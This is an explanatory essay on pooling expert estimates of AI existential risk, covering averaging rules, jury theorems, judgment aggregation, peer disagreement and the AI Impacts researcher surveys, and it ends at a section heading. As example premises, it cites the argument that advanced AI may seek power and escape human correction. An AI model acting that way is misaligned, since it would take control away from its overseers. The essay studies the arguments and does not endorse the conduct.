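# Combining expert views on AI risk by headcount or by argument quality

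## What it means to combine expert opinion by headcount or by argument

Expert aggregation means combining the views of several specialists into one answer. Courts, central banks and climate panels all do some version of this, as do researchers studying artificial intelligence. For AI, the usual question is how likely it is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Answers to this question are hard to combine because they can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and nobody can check them against earlier catastrophes of the same kind. Much of the disagreement is also about arguments, which people can accept or reject while looking at the same data.

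Combining expert views into a single answer by headcount means giving each respondent equal weight, whatever their reasons, as an opinion poll does. Combining them by argument means giving a view more weight when a better argument supports it. Even a headcount, which seems mechanical, involves a choice that can change the answer several-fold.

### Four summaries of the same five answers

Suppose five experts each give a probability that AI causes a catastrophe this century, and they answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. Anyone who wants one number has to pool these, that is, turn several people's probabilities into one. The obvious choice is the arithmetic mean,

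$$\bar p = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n},$$

which comes to 13.2%. The median, the middle answer in order of size, is 5%. A third method works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. One converts each answer to odds, multiplies all the odds together, takes the n-th root and converts the result back to a probability:

$$o_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}, \qquad O = (o_1 o_2 \cdots o_n)^{1/n}, \qquad p = \frac{O}{1+O}.$$

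This is the geometric mean of odds. For the five experts it gives odds of about 1 to 28, or 3.5%. A journalist might skip pooling and report the share of experts whose answers are at or above some threshold $t$, which is the number with $p_i \ge t$ divided by $n$. With a threshold of 10%, the headline is "40% of experts put the risk at 10% or more".

All four are headcounts, since nobody's reasons entered into any of them. They differ in how they respond when a single expert gives a different answer:

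| Summary | Original answers | Lowest answer falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | Highest answer rises from 50% to 90% | The 10% answer becomes 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.2% | 13.2% | 21.2% | 13.0% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| Share giving at least 10% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

High answers dominate the mean. The expert at 50% contributes 10 of its 13.2 percentage points, while a hundredfold cut in the lowest answer barely changes it. The same cut lowers the geometric mean of odds sharply, and a single answer of exactly zero would make it zero regardless of the other four, so anyone who uses it has to decide how to handle zeros first. The median is the same in every column. This protects against a crank, but it also means that an expert with excellent grounds for alarm has no more effect than one slightly above the middle. The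 threshold share halves when one person moves by a single percentage point. It also depends on the threshold chosen by whoever writes the headline, who could just as accurately say of the same five people that "60% of experts put the risk at 5% or less."

The right way to combine experts' probabilities depends on the nature of their disagreement. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts, one at 1% and one at 10%, and a listener who has no idea which to trust. The mean of the probabilities is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, is 3.2%. If the listener thinks that one of the two experts has the right picture and that each is equally likely to be the one, the mean is correct, because the rules of probability give half of 1% plus half of 10%.

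The odds method has a different advantage, which is that the order of pooling and updating doesn't matter when experts agree on the strength of new evidence. Suppose all five experts agree that new evidence triples the odds of catastrophe. Tripling each expert's odds also triples the pooled odds, so the group gets 9.7% either way. With the mean, the experts get 23% if they update first and then average, but 31% if they average first and then update. A group that pools by the mean therefore doesn't respond to evidence as one consistent reasoner would. Neither consideration seems decisive for AI risk, where experts differ partly in their whole picture of the problem and partly in the weight they give to particular facts.

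### The case for counting

The classic argument for headcount goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement. An odd number n of people vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right with the same probability p, which is greater than one half, and the votes are independent: learning that one voter is right tells you nothing about whether another is. The probability that the majority is right is then

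$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k},$$

and it rises with n and approaches certainty.

If three experts are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 43.2%. The majority is right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than any one expert. With eleven experts this rises to about 75%, and with 101 to about 98%. The votes behave like tosses of a coin slightly biased towards the truth, and the bias becomes clearer as the number of tosses grows.

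Averaging numerical estimates works in a similar way. Suppose each person's estimate equals the truth plus an independent random error with no bias up or down. The variance of the average is then one person's variance divided by the number of people, so the average of a hundred people's estimates has a typical error one tenth as large as one person's.

A weaker result holds even without independence. If each probability is scored by its squared distance from the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't), the squared error of the group's mean equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their answers. For the five experts, that variance is 0.035. If no catastrophe occurs, the members' squared errors average 0.053 and the mean's squared error is 0.017; if one occurs, the figures are 0.788 and 0.753. The mean's squared error can therefore never exceed the members' average,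 though the best member's may be much lower.

Counting also avoids the need to decide who is competent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any proxy for competence may mislead. For instance, excluding citizens without a degree might make an electorate less competent. For AI risk, possible proxies include publications in machine learning, employment at a leading laboratory, a forecasting record and years spent reading about the risk. Each picks out a different set of people, and there is no neutral way to decide which set are the experts.

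### What the theorem needs

Condorcet's theorem is about votes on questions with a right answer, so it fits probabilities poorly. If a thousand experts all put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and were asked to vote on whether it will happen, all of them would vote no, since that is the likelier answer. Reading the theorem as showing that the risk is close to zero would be a bad mistake, because every one of those experts thinks it is one in ten.

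The theorem also requires voters who are right more than half the time. If each of the 101 experts is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding people makes things worse. On most subjects, past answers show whether people meet this requirement, but no such record exists for existential catastrophes. When competence is unequal, the majority can also be less accurate than its best member. If an expert who is right 90% of the time joins a committee with two others who are right 55% of the time, the majority verdict is right only about 75% of the time.

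The reliability of a headcount depends most on independence, which is also the condition real groups are least likely to meet. Secret ballots don't guarantee it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people who never influence each other can still be right or wrong together because something else influenced them all, such as the same evidence, the same concepts and training, or even the same noisy room. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who work on the theory of democracy, call the independence premise "notoriously violated".

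In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2002) examine what happens when all voters share the same evidence. In their example, the wind carries an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror sees the hair, and every careful juror draws the wrong conclusion from it. In their model, the facts produce the evidence, the evidence produces the votes, and each juror has a better-than-even chance of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the majority becomes certain to match that ideal reading, but its chance of being right about the facts approaches and never exceeds the chance that the evidence is not misleading. In the journal version, Dietrich and List (2004) add that many expert panels are in the same position.

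Suppose there is a 70% chance that the shared evidence points the right way, and each expert reads it correctly 60% of the time. A single expert is then right with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. A majority vote among three experts is right 56% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right 69% of the time. A million experts would reach 70%, the ceiling set by the shared evidence.

The same thing happens to averages. If the errors of any two people have correlation ρ, then n people carry about as much information as

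$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A thousand people with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth two. In the limiting case, a thousand researchers have all taken their view of AI risk from one influential paper. Averaging their answers will cancel the slips they made in reading it, and what remains is the paper's own estimate with the paper's own mistakes. Such a poll is informative about how the paper was received, and it supplies little more evidence about AI than the paper does.

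In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, the philosopher Kelly borrows an example from G. A. Cohen, who studied philosophy at Oxford. Cohen noticed that nearly all Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while most of those trained at Harvard, where the distinction's leading critic taught, rejected it. A headcount of these philosophers would count their teachers' views several times. AI research also has schools with their own founding texts, and their members probably didn't reach their views on risk independently.

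Holding shared influences fixed may well make votes independent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem with repairing the theorem this way. In cases where the shared evidence is misleading, people are mostly wrong, so the competence condition fails. In a more modest theorem, Dietrich and Spiekermann show, on premises they consider defensible, that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". On their account, education and discussion also matter, which the classical theorem gives no reason to expect.

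However, discussion before a vote may make a panel's members less independent as well as better informed. When people share their sources, each has more evidence to draw on, but their judgments also become more alike.

### Argument quality and its stand-ins

The main case for weighing reasons is that if a thousand answers rest on one argument, checking that argument is more useful than collecting another thousand answers. Counting answers also discards the reasoning behind them. A poll treats two experts who say 1% identically, even if one worked through the arguments for a higher number and found a flaw in them, while the other had never considered the subject.

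Argument quality here means how well an argument's stated reasons support its conclusion. It has four parts: true premises, valid steps, no important omissions, and answers to objections. Consider the argument that advanced AI systems will seek power, that people will be unable to correct them, and that catastrophe will follow. Its first premise would be false if such systems turned out to have no lasting aims. Its steps would be invalid if a system could seek power, escape correction and still do only modest damage, because the conclusion would then need a further premise. It would omit something important if it ignored other AI systems that might restrain a dangerous one. And it would leave an objection unanswered if it included no reply to people who expect engineers to catch the problem in weaker systems first.

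A high-quality argument can still have a false conclusion if its evidence happens to be misleading, as with the windblown hair. An argument's quality is also separate from the confidence, fame or eloquence of the person making it.

Studies can't measure argument quality directly, so they use proxies. The simplest is familiarity. Researchers ask respondents whether they know the main arguments, then compare those who do with those who don't. But familiarity with an argument doesn't show whether the argument is good. The comparison also suffers from self-selection, because people who find an argument convincing are more likely to keep reading about it.

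Other studies have people rate rationales, the written reasons respondents give for their estimates. These ratings at least concern the reasons themselves, but raters may reward length, polish or agreement with their own opinions. One can also measure persuasiveness by counting how many people change their minds after hearing an argument. By this measure, a weak argument presented well can outscore a strong one presented badly, and a sound argument scores nothing if the audience will not listen.

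The most analytical stand-in is to split an argument into premises and ask for a probability on each. This shows where two people part ways, which no overall number can. It also takes for granted that the list of premises is complete, and the numbers attached to them are again just opinions. (Some elicitation methods instead weight experts by their scores on test questions with known answers. That grades the person and leaves the argument alone.)

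Whichever proxy for argument quality a study uses, someone has to judge the arguments. Formal logic can check whether the steps are valid once an argument is in a formal language, but deciding whether a premise is true or whether anything important is missing raises the original question again. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007), a philosophical paper on how to take advice, separates two questions: how good an advisor's judgment is, and what to do with the advice given some rating of that judgment. Elga offers no general answer to the first, which he compares in scope to asking when a body of evidence supports a hypothesis.

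Judges make mistakes about arguments partly because they have their own views on the disputed question, so an argument for the other side tends to look flawed. They can also miss an omission because they don't know the subject, or because they know it well and share the blind spots of others in the field. Kelly imagines a mathematician who has correctly proved a famous conjecture and shows the proof to one colleague after another, each of whom independently and wrongly declares it unsound.

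Using several judges to rate the arguments reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks. But the judges will disagree, and someone will have to combine their ratings, most likely by averaging them. Averaging would be a headcount of the judges instead of the experts, and it would depend on the same conditions as any headcount.

### When a group accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion

Counting votes on an argument's premises can give the opposite result from counting votes on its conclusion. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) starts from a puzzle that legal scholars noticed in courts with several judges. Suppose a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct broke it. One judge finds a contract but no breach, another finds conduct that would be a breach but no valid contract, and the third finds both. Two of the three judges think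 there was a contract and two think there was a breach, but two also think the defendant is not liable.

The same pattern can arise with three experts on AI who agree that catastrophe will follow if, and only if, two premises are both true:

| | AI will seek power | We will be unable to correct it | There will be a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | yes | no | no |
| Expert B | no | yes | no |
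| Expert C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although each expert here is consistent, the group accepts two premises by majority vote and rejects the conclusion they jointly imply, which List and Pettit call the discursive dilemma. Polling experts only about catastrophe follows what they call the conclusion-driven procedure, and gives the result that experts reject the danger by two to one. Polling them about the premises and then inferring the conclusion follows the premise-driven procedure, and gives the result that experts accept the danger. If there are three premises and A, B and C each reject a different one, each premise wins two to one even though all three experts deny the conclusion.

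No cleverer voting rule solves the problem. List and Pettit consider any rule that turns individual yes-or-no judgments into group judgments, and they require the rule to meet three conditions that look harmless. It must work for every combination of rational individual views, treat people alike, and treat propositions alike, so that two propositions with the same supporters get the same verdict. They prove that no rule that meets these conditions can guarantee a group view that is complete, consistent and closed under logic, meaning that the group also accepts whatever follows from what it accepts.

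A group could avoid this inconsistency in several ways, each with a different drawback. It could require more than a bare majority. With three propositions, a threshold of more than two thirds keeps the accepted set consistent, but every majority in the table is exactly two thirds, so the group would have no view on anything. It could let one person decide. Or its members could talk until their views line up along a single spectrum, with all the supporters of each proposition at one end. The majority would then agree with the median member on every question, and that member's views are consistent. A, B and C cannot be lined up in this way, so at least one of them would have to change their mind first.

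The group could instead use the premise-driven procedure, giving the premises priority and letting the conclusion follow. This still settles each premise by counting, without anyone asking whether A is right to think that we could correct a power-seeking system. The procedure also needs agreement on which propositions are the premises, and List and Pettit note that one person's conclusion may be another's premise. Expert B might be surer that there will be no catastrophe than of anything about AI's motives, and might have rejected the first premise for that reason. B would then think that a procedure starting from motives has the reasoning backwards. List and Pettit's theorem covers only outright acceptance and rejection, but a similar problem arises with probabilities, since multiplying a group's average probability for each premise may not give its average for the conclusion.

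### Equal weight or total evidence

Philosophers have long debated a smaller version of the problem of combining expert opinions, in which two people look at the same evidence and reach different conclusions. Each regards the other as an epistemic peer, which for Elga means someone just as likely to be right if the two disagree. The debate is about how far each should move toward the other's view.

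Elga answers that each should give the other's conclusion the same weight as their own. He argues for this equal weight view with the example of a horse race. You and a friend are equally good at judging finishes, but you think Horse A won and your friend thinks Horse B did. Suppose you were entitled to be 70% sure that you were right. Then over a long series of such disagreements, you could become very confident that you are the better judge without ever learning the official results. It would be absurd to reach that conclusion only because your friend kept disagreeing with you.

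One objection to giving peers equal weight is that people could then form opinions by polling. If 99 peers disagree with you, your own careful thinking counts for one part in a hundred. Elga accepts this, citing the effect Condorcet described. If 99 people as good at arithmetic as you agree on a different sum, you should believe them. But equal weight does not require taking every answer seriously. If two friends split a modest restaurant bill and one gets 28 dollars a head and the other 280, the first may reasonably dismiss the 280, because even before doing the sum they would expect a crazy-looking answer to be wrong.

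Kelly thinks the equal weight view lets opinions displace the evidence they were based on. If the evidence makes a hypothesis 20% likely, and you say 20% while I misread it and say 80%, equal weight moves us both to 50%. It would do the same if I had read the evidence correctly and you had misread it. The problem is worse when we both misread the evidence. If it supports 30%, but you say 70% and I say 90%, then on the equal weight view it becomes reasonable for us both to be 80% confident, although neither of us was reasonable before and we have shared only our mistaken estimates.

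Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, weighs both the original evidence and the fact that competent people read it as they did. Philosophers call the second kind higher-order evidence, roughly evidence about how well one has handled one's evidence. Chen and Worsnip, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, leave open how far that category explains disagreement between peers. On Kelly's view, the mathematician with the perfect proof should still lose some confidence when colleagues reject it, because nobody can be certain of having reasoned correctly. As more peers give their opinions, those opinions count for more relative to the original evidence, until with enough peers they determine what one should believe. But this holds only if the peers reached their views separately, since "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". The dispute remains open. *A Defense of the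 (Almost) Equal Weight View* addresses the asymmetry Kelly sees between a peer who read the evidence well and one who did not, and still concludes that equal weight, or something close to it, must be correct.

The two sides are closer than their labels suggest on how outsiders should judge AI risk. Kelly grants that an outsider who has no access to the evidence, and knows only that one well-informed person says 20% and another says 80%, can do no better than 50%. Many officials and journalists are in roughly that position, so a headcount may be the best thing available to them. But on Kelly's view, someone who has read and understood the arguments would be wrong to set them aside in favour of the poll.

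Equal weight applies only among peers, and Elga argues that on complicated subjects people have fewer peers than they think. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong on nearly all of it. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she has no reason to think Beth is as likely as she is to be right about it, so the equal weight view doesn't require her to give Beth's opinion the same weight as her own. Two AI researchers who disagree about catastrophe will often also disagree about how fast capabilities will grow, whether trained systems have goals, and how well institutions respond to warnings. Each may respect the other's intelligence and still not count the other as a peer on this question, and the people each does count as peers will mostly be those who already agree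 with them.

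## A simple poll: the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

The best-known headcount on AI risk is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. It polled AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the 2022 and 2023 waves in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in October 2025. The 2024 results do not seem to be out, so the newest published answers date from October 2023. Katja Grace, who has led all four waves, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys' methods in October 2025 that the 2024 results were "coming soon", but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still relied on the 2023 wave.

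### Invitations, payment and questions

For the 2023 wave, the team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people responded. An expert here is anyone with a recent paper at a competitive venue, and the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years.

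To test whether payment increased responses, the team offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to one pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid pilot group. The survey took about 15 minutes.

The full questionnaire was too long for one person, so the team assigned most questions to random subsets of respondents. For example, each person gave dates for only four of 39 tasks that AI might master, and each task received about 250 estimates. Because the subsets were random, each represents the respondents as a whole, with somewhat more noise. Random assignment also let the team try different versions of a question on different people, and for some questions the version made a large difference to the answers.

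Pooling the answers about timing took two steps. Respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities for each milestone, and the team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points. They then averaged the curves, so that the pooled probability of reaching the milestone by year t is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t),$$

where $F_i(t)$ is the probability on person i's curve. In 2023 this gave a 50% chance by 2047 of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2022 figure was 2060. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. The treatment of people who answered "never" is another such call. In 2022 the team replaced that answer with the latest year any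 other respondent had given, and in 2023 with 100 million years.

The answers about risk needed no curves. The team reported their means, their medians and the share of people at or above a threshold.

### The answers about risk

Every respondent was asked to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The last category is looser than existential catastrophe, since extinction is only an example of it.

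| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | Random half of 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | All 2022 authors at six venues with a findable address |
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% |
| Answers to the outcome question | 559 | 2,704 |
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% |
| Mean for "extremely bad" | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving it at least 10% | 48% | 38% |

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. A journalist could truthfully report either that most AI researchers expect AI to turn out well or that most see at least a 5% chance of disaster.

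The median answer for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the mean fell by a third between 2022 and 2023. In 2023, 42% of respondents gave less than 5%, 20% gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and 38% gave 10% or more. The median respondent was therefore in the second group, where 5% is the obvious round number to write. In 2022 the top group was larger, at 48%, but still just short of half, so the median respondent was again below it. If about 2% more of the 2022 respondents had written 10%, that year's median would have been 10%, and the 2023 result could have been reported as a halving of researchers' fear of AI.

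The mean fell because high answers became rarer and probably less extreme. If respondents who answered below 10% averaged 2% in both years, the rest averaged about 27% in 2022 and 20% in 2023.

The fall may not mean that anyone changed their mind. About a quarter of the 2022 respondents left the outcome question unanswered, compared with under 3% in 2023. If less worried respondents were more likely to leave it unanswered in 2022, part of the fall occurred because a larger share of people answered in 2023. The longer list of venues is a less likely cause, since the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar views to the full sample.

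### The 85% who did not answer

Chance alone would move the 38% by less than two percentage points either way. The larger worry is that people who answer a survey about the future of AI differ from people who don't. Call a researcher concerned if they would give at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome. If a fraction r of those invited respond, a is the share of respondents who are concerned and b is the unknown share of non-respondents who are, then the share among everyone invited is

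$$s = ra + (1-r)b.$$

With r = 0.15 and a = 0.38, s is about 6% if none of the non-respondents are concerned and about 91% if all of them are. Surveying ten times as many people at the same response rate would not change these bounds.

Neither extreme is believable. For 6% to be right, every concerned researcher invited must have replied, along with only one in ten of the others. For 91%, every unconcerned researcher must have replied, along with about one in sixteen of the concerned. It is more useful to compare how likely each group was to reply. If concerned researchers were k times as likely to reply as the others, the odds of concern among respondents are k times the odds among everyone invited. The 38% among respondents would then correspond to 29% of everyone invited if k were 1.5, and 17% if k were 3. If the unconcerned were 1.5 times as likely to reply, it would correspond to 48%.

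Readers argued about the size of this effect in January 2024, when AI Impacts announced the results on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways to do good. One commenter didn't think a 15% response rate could support conclusions about the field, and noted that some leading medical journals expect more than 60%. Another replied that a threefold effect seemed implausibly large, because response rates differed between demographic groups by about 1.5-fold at most.

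The invitation gave concerned researchers little extra reason to reply. It described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, though some recipients could have guessed from the team's names and the links to earlier waves. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. Including them would lower the 38% to 32% if none were concerned and raise it to 47% if all were. About 15,000 other people never opened the survey and had little but the email to judge it by.

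Of the people who started the survey, 95% finished it, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. In the FAQ, Grace works through a bad case for AI Impacts, in which the least concerned 5% dropped out and the least concerned 5% of the remainder skipped the extinction questions. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median. She adds that if sceptics had avoided the survey because they expected questions about extinction, more of those who did start should have quit on reaching them. This seems right, though the $50 payment gave sceptics who had started a reason to finish.

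Grace and colleagues also looked up public details of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents. Compared with the average invitee, authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond, women were about 66% as likely, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. These gaps affect the results only where the groups gave different answers, and the answers were mostly similar. Respondents in industry and academia had the same median, and 59% of the highly cited gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, against 58% of all respondents. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a higher median for extinction (10%, against 5% for Europe and North America), so having too few of them would make the results look slightly less alarming.

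A sample can match its field on employer, region and seniority and still contain too many worried people from each group. In the most direct check on this, respondents who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%, so that figure is not due to enthusiasts. All this makes a 1.5-fold selection effect much more plausible than a threefold one, and on that basis the true value behind the 38% could be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 50%.

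Self-selection can be far stronger when people choose to attend an event because of its topic. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), attendees at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of one of the AI Impacts extinction questions before the event began. Their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, although the two years between the surveys and small changes to the question may explain part of the gap.

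### The dispute over funding and purpose

Many of the survey's critics object to its funding and its questions. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, published soon after the results, linked AI Impacts' funding to effective altruism, many of whose supporters see AI as a threat to human survival. Some researchers suspected that this outlook had shaped the questions.

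Grace told the magazine that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI causing extinction, and that her colleagues' views vary more than people think. In the later AI Impacts FAQ, she argues that money for such surveys is easy to find, so nobody needs to please a funder. Much of the money went on paying respondents to reduce bias, and she thinks it would be "weird" to spend $100,000 on that and then slant the results. This is a good answer to a charge of rigging, but a weaker one to the charge that people who worry about extinction will tend to ask about it, since they would do so without pressure from a funder.

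Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume HLMI will be built. That assumption matters because someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance of ever being built, and an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance if it is, puts the chance of that outcome through HLMI at only 2.5%. But each respondent also received one of three questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment that did not make this assumption, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%.

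Grace defends the choice of topics by saying that half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms before any mention of extinction. In that part of the survey, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest figure for any of the eleven scenarios. Dietterich's refusal is still a small piece of evidence for the other side of the participation argument, since he looked at the questions, disliked their slant and left.

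Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that the list of venues left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Her objection is about who counts as an expert, so a higher response rate would not have met it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that surveying AI researchers may also bias the results towards optimism about the technology, because people who expect little of a field are less likely to make a career in it.

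There is less disagreement about forecasting skill. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting" and warn against treating the answers as a reliable guide to the truth. Dietterich doubts that most respondents did any careful risk analysis, and would rather see money go to research that does. Grace defends collecting the guesses anyway because policymakers already rely on guesses about AI, and because people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. Roughly a thousand published researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 10% or more, which is enough to rebut that claim whatever the other 15,000, including non-respondents, think.

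### Breadth without reasons

An equal-weight count is well suited to claims about how widespread a view is. It also shows the spread of opinion in a field, which a panel of hand-picked experts could easily miss. In 2023, 35% of respondents said a slower pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 27% chose the current pace and 39% a faster one. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Opinion may well have shifted, but the two figures don't establish a trend because the 2023 question had no option to stop.

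The count leaves out respondents' reasons, which might have explained two answers in the same survey that seem to conflict. When the team asked a random subset how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% said to a large extent or almost entirely. Yet 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so some researchers probably hold both views. They may have been thinking of the public's fears and have better-informed fears of their own, or they may not have meant 5% as a serious estimate.

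It is also unclear which catastrophes the respondents had in mind. Grace acknowledges in the AI Impacts FAQ that the answers don't separate literal extinction from permanent disempowerment and other extremely bad outcomes, and that some respondents wrote in dangers other than extinction. Without the respondents' reasons, it is impossible to tell how many of the 2,704 answers are independent.

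## How wording and answer format change survey results

Researchers' answers about AI depend partly on how the questions are presented. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by changing the wording, examples, order or answer format of questions about the same thing. AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to different versions of its questions, so a big gap between the groups' answers must come from the questions. The biggest gap in the 2023 survey was 69 years, between the answers to two questions that seem to be about the same event.

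### Every task or every occupation

One group of respondents estimated when HLMI would arrive, which the survey defined in terms of "every task". Another estimated when full automation of labor (FAOL) would arrive, meaning that "all occupations are fully automatable" because machines could do any of them better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

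If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Anyone who accepts this should give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI for every year t:

$$F_i^{\text{FAOL}}(t) \ge F_i^{\text{HLMI}}(t).$$

Averaging such curves preserves the inequality, so the pooled date for FAOL should be no later than the one for HLMI. But Grace and colleagues found that it was more than sixty years later in 2016, 2022 and 2023, with a gap of 104 years in 2022. By comparison, the HLMI date moved by only 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The gap is much smaller for early arrival, since respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037.

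The questions also differed in their assumptions, since only the HLMI group had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Without that assumption, a respondent who thinks war or a ban might halt research would give later dates, though the chance of a halt would probably have to be high to add 69 years.

The order of questions may matter more. Before the FAOL group reached the main question, they estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimated a date for it. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone who reads "every task" and pictures a typical one. The FAOL answers may therefore be more careful, or the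 exercise may have fixed respondents' attention on late dates.

Some respondents may also think that an occupation is more than its tasks, since a surgeon has to combine many tasks and take responsibility for the result. A survey could separate these explanations by asking some people about HLMI after the same questions on occupations, and dropping the assumption about science for others.

Grace and colleagues also estimated the date in a third way. They asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance during their time in it, then assumed progress would continue at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But progress in separate research areas doesn't amount to progress on every task, and Grace and colleagues call the estimate very rough, so it is only weak evidence for favouring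 the HLMI date.

### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

The survey also asked for dates in two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, half of the respondents said how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, but 10, 20 and 40 for HLMI. A person with a settled view should produce roughly the same curve in either format.

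Counting from 2023, the forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 34 years away (2057) in the fixed-years format and 17 years away (2040) in the fixed-probabilities format. The headline date of 2047 combines the two formats in nearly equal numbers, with 837 people in the first and 875 in the second. A different mix would have given a different headline date even if every respondent's answers stayed the same. The fixed-years format also gave later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

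One possible explanation is that unsure people lean towards small numbers. A small number means a low probability in the fixed-years format, which makes the forecast later, but a short wait in the fixed-probabilities format, which makes it earlier. Another is that the fixed-probabilities format presupposes that the chance will reach 90% at some point, so a respondent who doubts this has to write "never" in a space meant for a number. The survey didn't test either explanation.

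Some respondents had trouble with the answer format. The team discarded answers from 206 people whose probabilities fell over time, since the chance of reaching a milestone within 20 years can't be lower than the chance of reaching it within 10. Some of these people gave probabilities that added up to 100% on other questions, so they had probably been dividing 100% among the three dates.

General research on forecasting provides some evidence in favour of fixed probabilities. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compared the two formats using simulated forecasters and 1,147 real participants who each completed five surveys. In the simulation, questions with fixed probabilities recovered the forecasters' underlying skill. This supports using the format to find good forecasters, but it doesn't show that 17 years is a better estimate than 34, since a format can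 rank people reliably while shifting all their answers in the same direction.

### When the narrower event looks likelier

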